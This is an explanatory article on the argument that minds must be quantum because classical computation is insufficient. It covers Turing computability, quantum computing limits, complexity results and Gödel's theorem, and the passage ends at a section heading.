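# The argument that minds must be quantum because classical computation is insufficient

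## The argument and its premises

Defenders of the quantum-mind argument hold that human minds do something no ordinary computer could do, however large or fast. Since minds depend on brains, and brains are physical objects, they conclude that the brain must use some physical process that ordinary computers lack. They look for that process in quantum physics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and electrons. Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist and Nobel laureate, has defended the whole argument since the late 1980s. Since the 1990s he has worked with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff on where in the brain the process might occur.

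Stating the argument properly takes a few ideas from the theory of computation and a few from quantum physics. None of them is very hard, but some have a technical sense that departs from the everyday one. ("Computable", for instance, has nothing to do with speed.)

### Turing machines and what they can compute

When the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about computing in 1936, a computer was a person who did arithmetic by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts that many thousands of these people worked for businesses, governments and research establishments, and that Turing set out to describe exactly what such a worker does. Logicians now call his idealised worker a *Turing machine*. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and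 symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

A machine that adds one to a number needs only two rules. Suppose the number three is written on the tape as three strokes in a row, and the head starts on the leftmost. If the square holds a stroke, the head moves right. If the square is blank, the head writes a stroke and stops. The head passes three strokes and fills the first blank, so the tape now holds four. Longer tables of equally simple rules are enough for everything a digital computer does, and a single *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other by following a description of that machine on its own tape. A laptop falls short of being a universal machine only because its memory is finite.

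A function is *computable* if some Turing machine gives its value for every input after finitely many steps, even if those steps would take longer than the age of the universe. Numbers can be computable too. π is computable even though its digits never end, because a Turing machine can produce as many of them as we want.

Some functions that are easy to define are not computable. The standard example is the *halting function*. If all Turing machines are numbered, h(n) is 1 if machine n eventually stops when started on the input n, and 0 if it runs for ever. Watching a machine cannot establish that it runs for ever, because a machine that has run for a million steps may stop at the next one. No other method works for every n either. If some machine H computed h, one could build a machine D that runs H on n, then loops for ever if H outputs 1 and stops if H outputs 0. But D also has a number,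 d. When started on d, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Uncomputable functions are also common. All programs can be listed one after another, but there are too many functions on whole numbers for any list to include them all. Turing machines can therefore compute only a tiny portion of these functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains.

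In *classical computation*, the machine is in one definite state at every step. Every ordinary digital computer works this way, whatever software it runs. A proof that no Turing machine can do something therefore applies to all these computers, including those not yet built, which is why the quantum-mind argument has such broad scope.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out with pencil and paper by following rules mechanically. Few logicians doubt this claim, which is called the Church–Turing thesis. The *physical* Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, with random bits if needed, can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each published a version of it in 1985. Despite the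 similar name, the reasons Church and Turing gave for their own thesis do not support the physical one, whose truth depends on the laws of physics.

A program can simulate the solar system by taking the positions, speeds and masses of the planets, calculating the gravitational pulls between them, moving every planet along by an hour's travel, and repeating. Using steps of a minute reduces the error. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, a review of Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) uses the planets to separate two claims that are easy to confuse, that a system's behaviour is computable and that the system itself computes. Planets don't manipulate symbols, but their motion is the result of computable physics. Similarly, a computer might be able to simulate a brain even if the brain's own activity were not computation.

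The thesis includes the words "to any desired precision" because most physical theories let quantities such as position vary continuously, while a Turing machine handles discrete symbols. Deutsch pointed out that perfect simulation therefore fails even for ordinary classical systems. The thesis includes random bits to account for processes like radioactive decay. Suppose an observer watches a radioactive sample and records 1 for each second in which at least one atom decays and 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random and the record goes on forever, then with probability one no Turing machine generates that sequence, since there are far more infinite sequences than programs. Yet nobody can use such a record to look up the values of a chosen function, such as the halting function. Turing remarked that a machine with a random element can do more than one without, but the Stanford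 Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this does not mean it can compute more.

Whether the physical thesis is true is an open question. The mathematicians Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that the three-dimensional wave equation has solutions that start from a computable state but that no Turing machine can even approximate. Nobody knows whether such a starting state can physically occur. Penrose's argument requires the thesis to be false, and specifically to fail in brains, so a mathematical possibility of this kind is not enough.

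### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

A classical bit is 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart, the *qubit*, can also be in a *superposition*, a weighted combination of the two written as $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$. Measuring it gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. The weights can be negative, so they can cancel each other, which probabilities can't do. A superposition is therefore different from plain ignorance, such as not knowing which side of a coin under a cup is facing up.

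One quantum operation turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|1\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. After one application to a qubit in state 0, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two applications with no measurement in between, the two contributions to 1 cancel and the result is always 0, whereas a coin shaken twice is still as random as a coin shaken once.

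*Entanglement* is superposition spread over several objects. Two qubits can share the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. Measuring either one gives a random result, but the two results always agree, however far apart the qubits are. Neither qubit has a state of its own that accounts for the agreement. A pair of gloves in two boxes will also match, but experimenters can measure entangled particles in several ways, and the results then match more closely than they could if each particle had carried its answers from the start.

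*Decoherence* is the loss of usable superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. Suppose a stray photon bounces off the single qubit from the earlier example between its two operations, so that the photon's path afterwards depends on whether the qubit was 0 or 1. The two contributions to 1 are then tied to different photon paths and no longer cancel. The final measurement gives 0 or 1 at random, as it would for the coin. Builders of quantum computers work hard to prevent this, usually with isolation and often with extreme cold.

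In the textbook account, measurement ends a superposition and leaves one of the alternatives, picked at random. Physicists call this *collapse*, and they disagree about what it is, or whether it really happens. Penrose looks to collapse for the physics he thinks is missing.

In a weak sense everything is quantum, including every organ in the body. Chemistry and transistors both depend on quantum physics, but a chip full of transistors performs classical computation because each of its bits is in a definite state at each step. *Quantum computation* relies on superposition and entanglement. When defenders of the argument conclude that minds are quantum, they must mean that thinking or experience similarly depends on superposition, entanglement or collapse, in a way that a classical description of the brain would miss.

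### The argument step by step

With X standing for whatever minds do and computers supposedly cannot, the argument runs:

1. Minds do X.
2. No classical computation does X.
3. Minds are physical: whatever a mind does, it does through physical processes in a brain.
4. Only quantum physics could supply X.
5. So minds depend on quantum physics.

Penrose argues that classical computation cannot account for mathematical understanding. He starts from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, and argues that mathematicians can recognise truths in a way no program could fully reproduce. Others argue that classical computation cannot account for experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain.

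Premises 1 to 3 already imply a conclusion about physics, and Maudlin sets out the reasoning in order to attack it. Suppose a computer could simulate the physics of a mathematician's brain. Given a question, the simulated brain would eventually produce the mathematician's answer. The computer would then be doing X, which contradicts premise 2. So no computer can simulate the physics of the brain, and the physical Church–Turing thesis fails for the brain. This step works if X shows in outward behaviour, such as the answers a person types. It is much less clear that it works if X is experience, since a simulation might give all the right answers and feel nothing.

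Premise 4 identifies the physics, which for Penrose is a new quantum theory of collapse that physicists do not yet have. Existing quantum mechanics would not serve his argument, because a computer can calculate how a superposition develops between measurements, and in the textbook theory measurement outcomes are random, which is no better a basis for mathematical insight. Penrose proposes that superpositions collapse by themselves through an effect of gravity, with outcomes that are neither random nor the product of any algorithm. He calls this *objective reduction*. Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells, and their joint theory is called Orch OR, for orchestrated objective reduction.

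Two more premises do work in the argument, though its defenders seldom list them.

- Premise H: humans escape the limit. Premise 2 usually rests on a theorem about what machines or formal systems cannot do. To assert premise 1 alongside it is to assume that the same limit does not bind human beings, under the same conditions and by the same standard of success.
- Premise Q: quantum physics removes the limit. People usually reach premise 4 by elimination: classical physics cannot supply X, so quantum physics must. Crossing one candidate off the list does not show that the remaining candidate can do the job. For that, quantum physics, in its present or some future form, has to make X possible.

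Premise H concerns people and premise Q concerns matter, and evidence for one has no bearing on the other. Mathematicians might have abilities that no machine has, even if quantum physics does nothing to explain them. Nature might also contain uncomputable processes that play no part in human thinking.

### Penrose's four positions and Chalmers's three questions

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose sorts views about computation and awareness into four positions:

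- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce the feeling of awareness.
- B: Awareness comes from the physical action of the brain. A computer can simulate that action, but the simulation alone produces no awareness.
- C: The right physical action produces awareness, and no computer can properly simulate that action.
- D: Nothing physical, computational or otherwise scientific can explain awareness.

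Penrose holds C. On both B and C, simulating a brain does not by itself make a computer conscious, but the two views differ on what the computer could do. On B, a simulated person might converse exactly as a conscious one does indefinitely, whereas Penrose expects that a computer-controlled robot would reveal its lack of consciousness if it were questioned for long enough.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objected that this list runs together three separate questions:

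- What does it take to *simulate* the brain's physical action?
- What does it take to *evoke* experience, that is, to bring it about?
- What does it take to *explain* experience?

Each question has three possible answers: computation is enough, physics is enough but only with features beyond computation, or not even physics is enough. The three questions allow 27 combinations of answers, and Penrose lists four incomplete ones.

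| Penrose's position | Simulating the brain's action | Evoking experience | Explaining experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computation is enough | Computation is enough | No answer given |
| B | Computation is enough | Physics beyond computation | No answer given |
| C | Physics beyond computation | Physics beyond computation | No answer given |
| D | No answer given | No answer given | Not even physics is enough |

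Evoking experience is different from explaining it. Chalmers writes that almost everyone would agree that an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person's brain would have experiences too. It does not follow that a complete physical description of that brain would explain *why* it has them. Position D concerns only the explanation of experience, so it does not compete with the other three. Chalmers holds both A and D. He thinks the right computation would produce humanlike behaviour and experience, but neither a computational nor a physical account alone would explain the experience. Chalmers reads Daniel Dennett as answering "computation" to all three questions, while the neurophysiologist John Eccles answers "not even physics" to each.

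Chalmers objects that a case for C, however good, is not a case against D, although Penrose seems to treat it as one. Most of *Shadows of the Mind* concerns simulation. If its argument about simulation succeeded, it would refute both A and B, because each implies that a computer can simulate what the brain does, but it would not address the question of explanation.

The same questions distinguish the versions of the numbered argument. If X is mathematical understanding, premise 2 means that no computer can simulate what the mathematician's brain does. If X is experience, premise 2 may mean that computation cannot evoke experience, or that it cannot explain it. These claims need different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

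### Who has held the argument, and how it stands today

The half of the argument directed against machines is older than the quantum half. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, so for any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but a mind can see is true. He concluded that minds cannot be machines, which did not require a theory of what they were instead. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) described the paper's purpose as showing that minds were not Turing machines. The 1961 paper does mention radioactive decay, a quantum process, but as part of a machine rather than a mind. Lucas imagined a machine that makes some of its choices by counting decays of radium atoms, and argued that his conclusion would still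 apply to it.

Penrose supplied the physics in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and then in *Shadows of the Mind*. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) summed up the two books as arguing that without new physics nobody can understand natural minds or construct artificial ones. The journal *Psyche* published responses to the second book. In his reply to nine commentators, Penrose (1996) observed that they had mostly addressed the logic, with comparatively little about the physics and almost nothing about the biology. He was willing to proceed as if the case for the physics depended on the logic, but he did not entirely agree that it did, because he saw other strong reasons for the kind of physical process he was proposing.

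Most logicians and philosophers who have written on the Gödelian half of the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where. It still draws replies, including a new objection in the logic paper *Provability of Consistency* (2026). *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) calls Penrose's argument contentious and treats the computability of minds as one of the deepest open questions in its area. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classified fourteen challenges to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, and listed the Lucas–Penrose objection separately from the appeal to quantum properties. They filed the first under what a system can compute and the second under what it consists of, so a reader can accept either without the other. Penrose still holds both. In a 2024 conversation that the Foundational Questions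 Institute posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he again defended the view that no computable physics can account for consciousness, and discussed wave-function collapse as a possible source of what such physics lacks.

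## What "classical computation is insufficient" can mean

Premise 2 of the argument is that no classical computation does X, where X is whatever sets minds apart. But a computer can fall short of a task in more than one way, and people who call classical computation insufficient have meant at least four different things:

- The task is uncomputable, so no Turing machine can do it however long it runs.
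- The task is computable, but a classical computer would take far longer over it than a brain does.
- The task needs more memory than a brain could hold if it stored information as a classical computer does.
- A classical computer could do the task, but would have no experience while doing it.

Quantum computation is faster than classical computation on certain tasks. It does not make uncomputable functions computable, it reduces memory requirements very little, and nobody has shown that it has any bearing on experience.

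### Uncomputable tasks

A standard quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. It can compute everything a Turing machine can because one quantum gate flips a qubit when two others are both 1, and copies of this gate are enough to build any ordinary logic circuit. If the qubits start as definite 0s and 1s, such a circuit never puts them into superposition, so the quantum computer behaves as a classical one.

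For the other half, a Turing machine has to simulate the quantum computer. The state of n qubits is a list of $2^n$ weights, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Gates change the list by simple arithmetic. With two qubits the list has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and it begins as (1, 0, 0, 0) if both qubits are 0. The first gate acts on the first qubit and turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. To apply it, the program replaces the entries for 00 and 10 with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and does the same for 01 and 11, which gives (1/√2, 0, 1/√2, 0). A second gate flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1. This swaps the last two entries and gives (1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2), which is the entangled pair $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. The program keeps a single list for both qubits, so the distance between them in the laboratory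 doesn't affect the simulation.

Squaring the entries gives the probability of each result. The program has to round numbers like 1/√2, but gates keep the sum of the squares at 1, so rounding errors add up slowly and a few more digits keep them as small as we want. If the quantum computer gives the right value of some function at least two times in three, the program can calculate which answer has a probability above one half and print it.

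Each extra qubit doubles the list of amplitudes. Fifty qubits need about $10^{15}$ amplitudes, or 18 petabytes at the usual 16 bytes each. Three hundred qubits need about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real computer could store them. But a Turing machine has unlimited tape, and computability places no limit on running time, so the result is still computable, however much time and memory the simulation takes.

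The program can avoid using all that memory by working out one final amplitude at a time, adding up the contributions of every path that leads to it. When a qubit starts at 0 and goes through the same operation twice, as in the earlier example, two paths lead to 1. The path 0→0→1 contributes (1/√2)(1/√2) = 1/2, the path 0→1→1 contributes (1/√2)(−1/√2) = −1/2, and they cancel. The program stores only the current path and a running total, then reuses the space for the next path. A circuit of a thousand such gates can have $2^{1000}$ paths, but a thousand bits are enough to label any one of them.

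Computer scientists state this result as "BQP lies inside PSPACE". BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most one chance in three of error. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A classical computer can therefore do anything a quantum computer does quickly, using a modest amount of memory, though it may take much longer.

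The randomness of measurement makes no new function computable either, although it can yield sequences that no Turing machine could generate. Suppose a coin-tossing machine gives the right value of a function at least two times in three. A machine without coins can simulate every possible outcome of one toss, then two, and so on, adding up the probability of the branches that have halted with each answer. Eventually one answer's total passes one half, and that answer must be right, because the wrong answers together never exceed a third. A coin-tossing machine therefore cannot compute the halting function, because no ordinary Turing machine can.

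A quantum computer could compute the halting function in one case, if the angle of one of its gates were a number whose digits encoded that function. Running the gate often enough would reveal the digits. But a coin whose bias encoded the same digits would work just as well, so this exception doesn't depend on quantum physics, and nobody knows how to obtain either the gate or the coin.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it a common misconception that Penrose thinks the brain is a quantum computer, which would be "much weaker than he wants". Aaronson once asked Penrose why he didn't go further than uncomputable physics and conjecture that the brain can solve problems that even a machine with a built-in device for answering every halting question couldn't solve. Penrose said he would conjecture that too.

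It is not obvious what it would mean for a person to do something uncomputable, because people live for a limited time and hear a limited number of questions. Aaronson points out that a finite table could in principle list someone's reply to every question anybody might ask within a million years, and a Turing machine can easily look up entries in such a table. In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose grants this, but denies that the table would be a proper simulation, since it gives no reason to believe that its statements are true. Aaronson thinks this looks like a retreat from position C to position B. If giving the right answers is not enough, and one has to examine the machine's inner workings to see whether it understands, then the claim is no longer that computers cannot simulate what people do.

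Penrose could fairly reply that the halting function for the first million machines also fits in a finite table, but this doesn't make the halting function computable, because uncomputability always concerns an unlimited range of questions. But then the claim about people must concern what they could do with unlimited time, memory and paper, and nobody has observed people in those conditions.

A message of a thousand characters, using 26 letters and a space, can take about $10^{1431}$ forms, so a table with an entry for each would not fit in the universe. The objection may instead be that no program of reasonable size could converse as Winston Churchill did. That may be true, but Aaronson observes that it is a claim about efficiency, which a different branch of mathematics studies, and he doubts that anyone could prove it.

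### Computable but too slow

Quantum computers gain most on problems with a hidden regularity that interference can reveal. The best-known example is factoring, for which Peter Shor published a fast quantum algorithm in 1994. To factor 15, take successive powers of 7 and keep the remainders after dividing by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating with period 4. Half the period is 2, so take the second remainder, which is 4. The numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (This method fails for some starting numbers, in which case one tries another.) When the number to factor is hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm puts a huge range of powers into superposition, then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values that can be used to work out the period.

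Aaronson's list of dramatic speed-ups also includes solving Pell's equation (a classic problem about whole numbers), simulating quark-gluon plasmas and approximating the Jones polynomial, a quantity from knot theory. Quanta Magazine (2025) described a more recent example, in which a researcher named Jordan applied the quantum Fourier transform to a well-known class of optimisation problems so that better solutions had larger amplitudes.

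The quantum speedup is smaller when a problem has no regularity to exploit. Grover's algorithm finds the right item among $2^n$ candidates in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, so searching a trillion candidates takes about a million steps. *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, a post on Aaronson's blog, gives the example of Circuit SAT, the problem of finding an input that makes a given logic circuit output 1. Researchers strongly believe that classical computers need about $2^n$ steps to solve this for a circuit with $n$ inputs.

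None of these advantages is certain to last, because they are all measured against the best known classical methods. Nobody has proved that classical computers cannot factor quickly. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Some quantum advantages have already disappeared, including an exponential speedup for a problem about integer equations (Robin Kothari, Ryan O'Donnell and Kewen Wu, *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS∞ anymore*, accepted for the theory conference STOC 2026).

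Quantum computers also have no dramatic advantage in deciding yes-or-no properties of a huge collection of *random* bits, at least for most such collections. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this follows from a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved using an internal Claude model. The result doesn't affect quantum speed-ups for factoring or simulating chemistry, but it makes it less likely that a brain could get a large quantum speed-up on a difficult judgement unless the task had the right kind of structure.

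*Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) found no evidence that brains can factor large numbers, or do anything similarly complex, at the speed a quantum computer would allow. Most people would need paper and some time to work out that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Aaronson adds that being able to solve Pell's equation would hardly have helped early humans have more children.

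This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people are also slow at long multiplication, which classical computers do easily, and we don't conclude that neurons can't carry out classical computation. The brain might use quantum algorithms for something other than conscious arithmetic, such as vision. A defender of this idea would have to name a task that brains do faster than any classical machine of comparable size could, and so far nobody has. Seeing and talking were once plausible candidates, but programs on ordinary hardware now do both.

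Even a real quantum advantage might not matter at the problem sizes brains deal with. Litt and colleagues compare a polynomial method that takes $9000n^7$ steps with an exponential one that takes $2^n$. The polynomial method takes far fewer steps when n is large, but it takes more until n reaches 54.

| n | $9000n^7$ steps | $2^n$ steps | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{6}$ | Exponential |
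| 40 | $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | Exponential |
| 53 | $1.06 \times 10^{16}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{15}$ | Exponential |
| 54 | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | Polynomial |
| 100 | $9.0 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | Polynomial |

Litt and colleagues suggest that input sizes up to n = 53 may cover all the usual cases. That may well be true if n counts the options a person weighs in a decision, but each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if n counts those, a method with $2^n$ steps would never finish in practice. The formula is also invented, but the example does show that knowing one method is polynomial and another exponential isn't enough to determine which is faster for a given brain on a given task.

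### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A real case appeared in October 2026, with numbers far more extreme than those in the table. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. An instance is a list of conditions, each with up to three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to determine whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try. Better methods reduce this to roughly $1.3^n$, which is still exponential.

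In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps. A stronger version, SETH, states roughly that when the conditions may be longer, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all the choices. Hundreds of papers have assumed one or the other. In January 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* described SETH as "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

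Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier, without human input. Claude runs on classical computers, so a classical computation disproved this supposed limit on classical computation. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that two researchers soon posted simpler versions of the proof.

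The new algorithms take about $2^{Cn \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps, where C is a constant. The exponent is no longer a fixed multiple of n, because the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the factor is 1 when n is 65,536, about 0.66 when n is $2^{100}$, and 0.13 when n is $2^{10{,}000}$. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why it shrinks so slowly. Anthropic's algorithm turns the problem into one large sum over many linked tables, rewrites the sum as a combination of easier ones, merges groups of tables and repeats. Each round squares the number of tables but reduces the exponent only by a constant factor.

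Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before the method beats the best older ones. For 3-SAT in general, his improved version needs about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. In the easier case where the formula has as many conditions as variables, it needs about $2^{420}$ conditions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical, because it tries every choice on any input that would fit in any computer's memory.

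The limit has therefore moved only a little. According to Computational Complexity, the method yields nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to an older, weaker conjecture from 1990 in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It allows algorithms as fast as the new ones, but rules out any that would reduce the exponent from L, the length of the input, to something like $L^{0.99}$. The conjecture remains plausible, and they show that many results based on ETH still hold under it almost unchanged.

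The refutation matters to the quantum-mind argument mainly as a warning. Experts believed for 25 years that classical computers could not do something, on the grounds that nobody had found a way, and they were wrong. The claim that classical computation is too slow for minds rests on the same kind of grounds, with much less study behind it, because nobody has stated precisely which problem a mind solves.

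The failure of ETH does not mean that quantum speed-ups are disappearing. ETH was a claim about classical algorithms for one family of problems, and its failure does not affect factoring or Grover's advantage on Circuit SAT. The new algorithms apply only when the conditions have a fixed maximum length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for conditions of any length is still open. On 3-SAT, plain Grover search takes about $1.41^n$ steps, which was slower than the best classical methods even before the new algorithms.

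### More memory than the brain has

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, argues from storage capacity rather than speed. He estimates how much information a lifetime of experience contains and concludes that a brain working as a classical computer could not hold it all. He reasonably assumes that if the brain produces experience, two experiences that feel different must correspond to two different brain states.

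He begins with what he calls a stimulus frame, the smallest unit of sensation that a person could tell apart from others. For vision, he takes a high-definition video frame of about 50 million bits and compresses it to 25,000. Hearing adds 320 bits, and smell and taste add 40 each. Touch adds 150,000 bits, 10 for each of 15,000 patches of skin. The total is 175,400 bits, which he rounds up to 200,000.

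A sip of red wine is surprising if the previous sip was white, but not if it was red. The experience at any moment therefore depends on earlier moments as well as on present sensation. Knight extends this dependence to every frame since birth, and concludes that specifying the experience of the nth frame takes n times 200,000 bits. At 15 frames a second, 100 years contain 47.3 billion frames, which requires $9.46 \times 10^{15}$ bits. He calculates the brain's capacity by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so the requirement is 3.4 times the capacity.

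The step fails because a state can depend on the whole past without storing it. A shop till that shows the day's total depends on every sale but stores only one number. Knight emphasises that the *order* of events matters too. A total doesn't depend on order, but the state of a machine with only three states can. One such machine reads a binary number from left to right and keeps the remainder after division by 3. For each new digit it doubles the old remainder, adds the digit, and takes the remainder again. Changing any single digit, even the first of a billion, changes the result. The order of the digits also matters, since 10 leaves remainder 2 and 01 leaves remainder 1. The machine needs only two bits of memory to read a billion digits, whereas by Knight's reckoning it would need a billion.

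Knight's principle requires the brain to have enough states to distinguish the experiences a person could be having *now*. That number would be as large as the number of possible life histories only if every difference in the past, even in one frame from one afternoon decades ago, changed how things feel today. The wine example shows only that the last sip matters. Knight says that the dependence does not require explicit memory and that even a minuscule effect is enough. But his argument starts from experiences that feel different, and an effect too small for anyone to notice doesn't make two experiences feel different.

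The result of the arithmetic is also sensitive to his other assumptions, even if we accept that the brain must store every frame. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, and the changes accumulate.

| Assumption | Bits required | Multiple of the brain's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's own figures | $9.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 3.4 |
| 175,400 bits per frame, without rounding up | $8.3 \times 10^{15}$ | 2.9 |
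| 16 waking hours a day instead of 24 | $5.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 2.0 |
| Touch compressed tenfold | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.5 |

The last change, a mild one, is to compress touch by a factor of ten. Knight compresses vision about 2,000 times because neighbouring points in a scene are usually alike, but he doesn't compress touch, although neighbouring patches of skin under a shirt are usually alike too. This change alone brings the total below the brain's capacity, even for someone who never sleeps.

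Suppose the shortfall were real. Knight gives three possible explanations: the brain does not produce all of consciousness, it uses some non-classical mechanism such as quantum computation, or current estimates of its capacity are badly off. Quantum storage would not make up the difference. Although 50 qubits have about $10^{15}$ amplitudes, nobody can read the amplitudes out. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring n qubits yields at most n bits of information, so a brain that had to recall $9.46 \times 10^{15}$ bits would need at least that many qubits to store them. Quantum devices can use less working memory on a few specially designed tasks, but this does not reduce the number of qubits needed to store a record. That leaves an immaterial contribution to consciousness or a wrong estimate. The estimate multiplies three rough averages, so an error of a factor of 3.4 would not be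 large.

### The task without the experience

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as separable in principle, so a computer's success at a task does not settle whether it has experience. An argument that computers lack experience likewise gives no reason to expect them to fail at any task.

Writers on quantum minds sometimes move from one kind of insufficiency to another without saying so. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) begins with the worry that a purely algorithmic and deterministic view of the brain leaves little room for free will or for *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. It then asks whether the brain is a quantum computer, and describes Orch OR, whose conscious events are supposed to be uncomputable. But a quantum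 computer also runs algorithms, so anyone who finds no room for qualia in an algorithm should have the same difficulty with a quantum one. Uncomputable physics would avoid algorithms, but Aaronson asked in his lecture why it would feel like something to be a Turing machine that can also solve the halting problem, if being an ordinary Turing machine feels like nothing.

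## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The claim that people do something uncomputable rests mainly on a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem, which nobody disputes, establishes a limit on formal systems. The dispute is about whether that limit shows that people differ from formal systems.

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine can list all the theorems. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction on the whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, it proves every sentence.

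### Building G(F)

Gödel began by turning sentences into numbers. For example, the digit 1 could stand for the symbol 0, 2 for S (meaning "the number after"), 3 for the equals sign and 4 for the variable x. The sentence 0=0 then has the number 131, and S0=S0, which means that 1 equals 1, has the number 21321. Proofs can have numbers too, with a 9 between lines. If a tiny system has 0=0 as its axiom and a rule that lets us put S in front of both sides of an equation, then those two sentences form a proof of S0=S0, numbered 131921321. We can check the proof by splitting the number at the 9 and confirming that the first line is the axiom and the second follows by the rule.

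A real system has more symbols and longer codes, but checking a proof is still routine calculation. "Number p codes a proof in F of sentence number m" is therefore a statement of arithmetic about p and m, much like "p is divisible by m", and F can express it.

Gödel's other device applies a formula to its own number. The formula x=0 has the number 431. Replacing x with 431 gives the sentence 431=0, which is false but properly formed. Logicians call this *diagonalising* the formula. In the system's own notation 431 is a row of 431 S's followed by 0, so the number of the new sentence has 434 digits. Getting from 431 to that long number is again routine calculation, which F can express. Now take this formula:

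U(x): no number codes a proof in F of the sentence that results from diagonalising formula number x.

U(x) has a number of its own, u. Diagonalising U(x) means replacing x with u, and the result is the *Gödel sentence* of F:

G(F): no number codes a proof in F of the sentence that results from diagonalising formula number u.

But formula number u is U(x), and diagonalising it gives G(F). So G(F) is true exactly when F does not prove G(F). G(F) is an ordinary claim about whole numbers. The philosopher Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that it is equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

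Suppose F proves G(F). Then some number codes the proof, and F has enough arithmetic to check it. So F also proves that some number codes a proof of G(F). This contradicts G(F), so F is inconsistent. Therefore a consistent F doesn't prove G(F), which makes G(F) true.

### The two theorems

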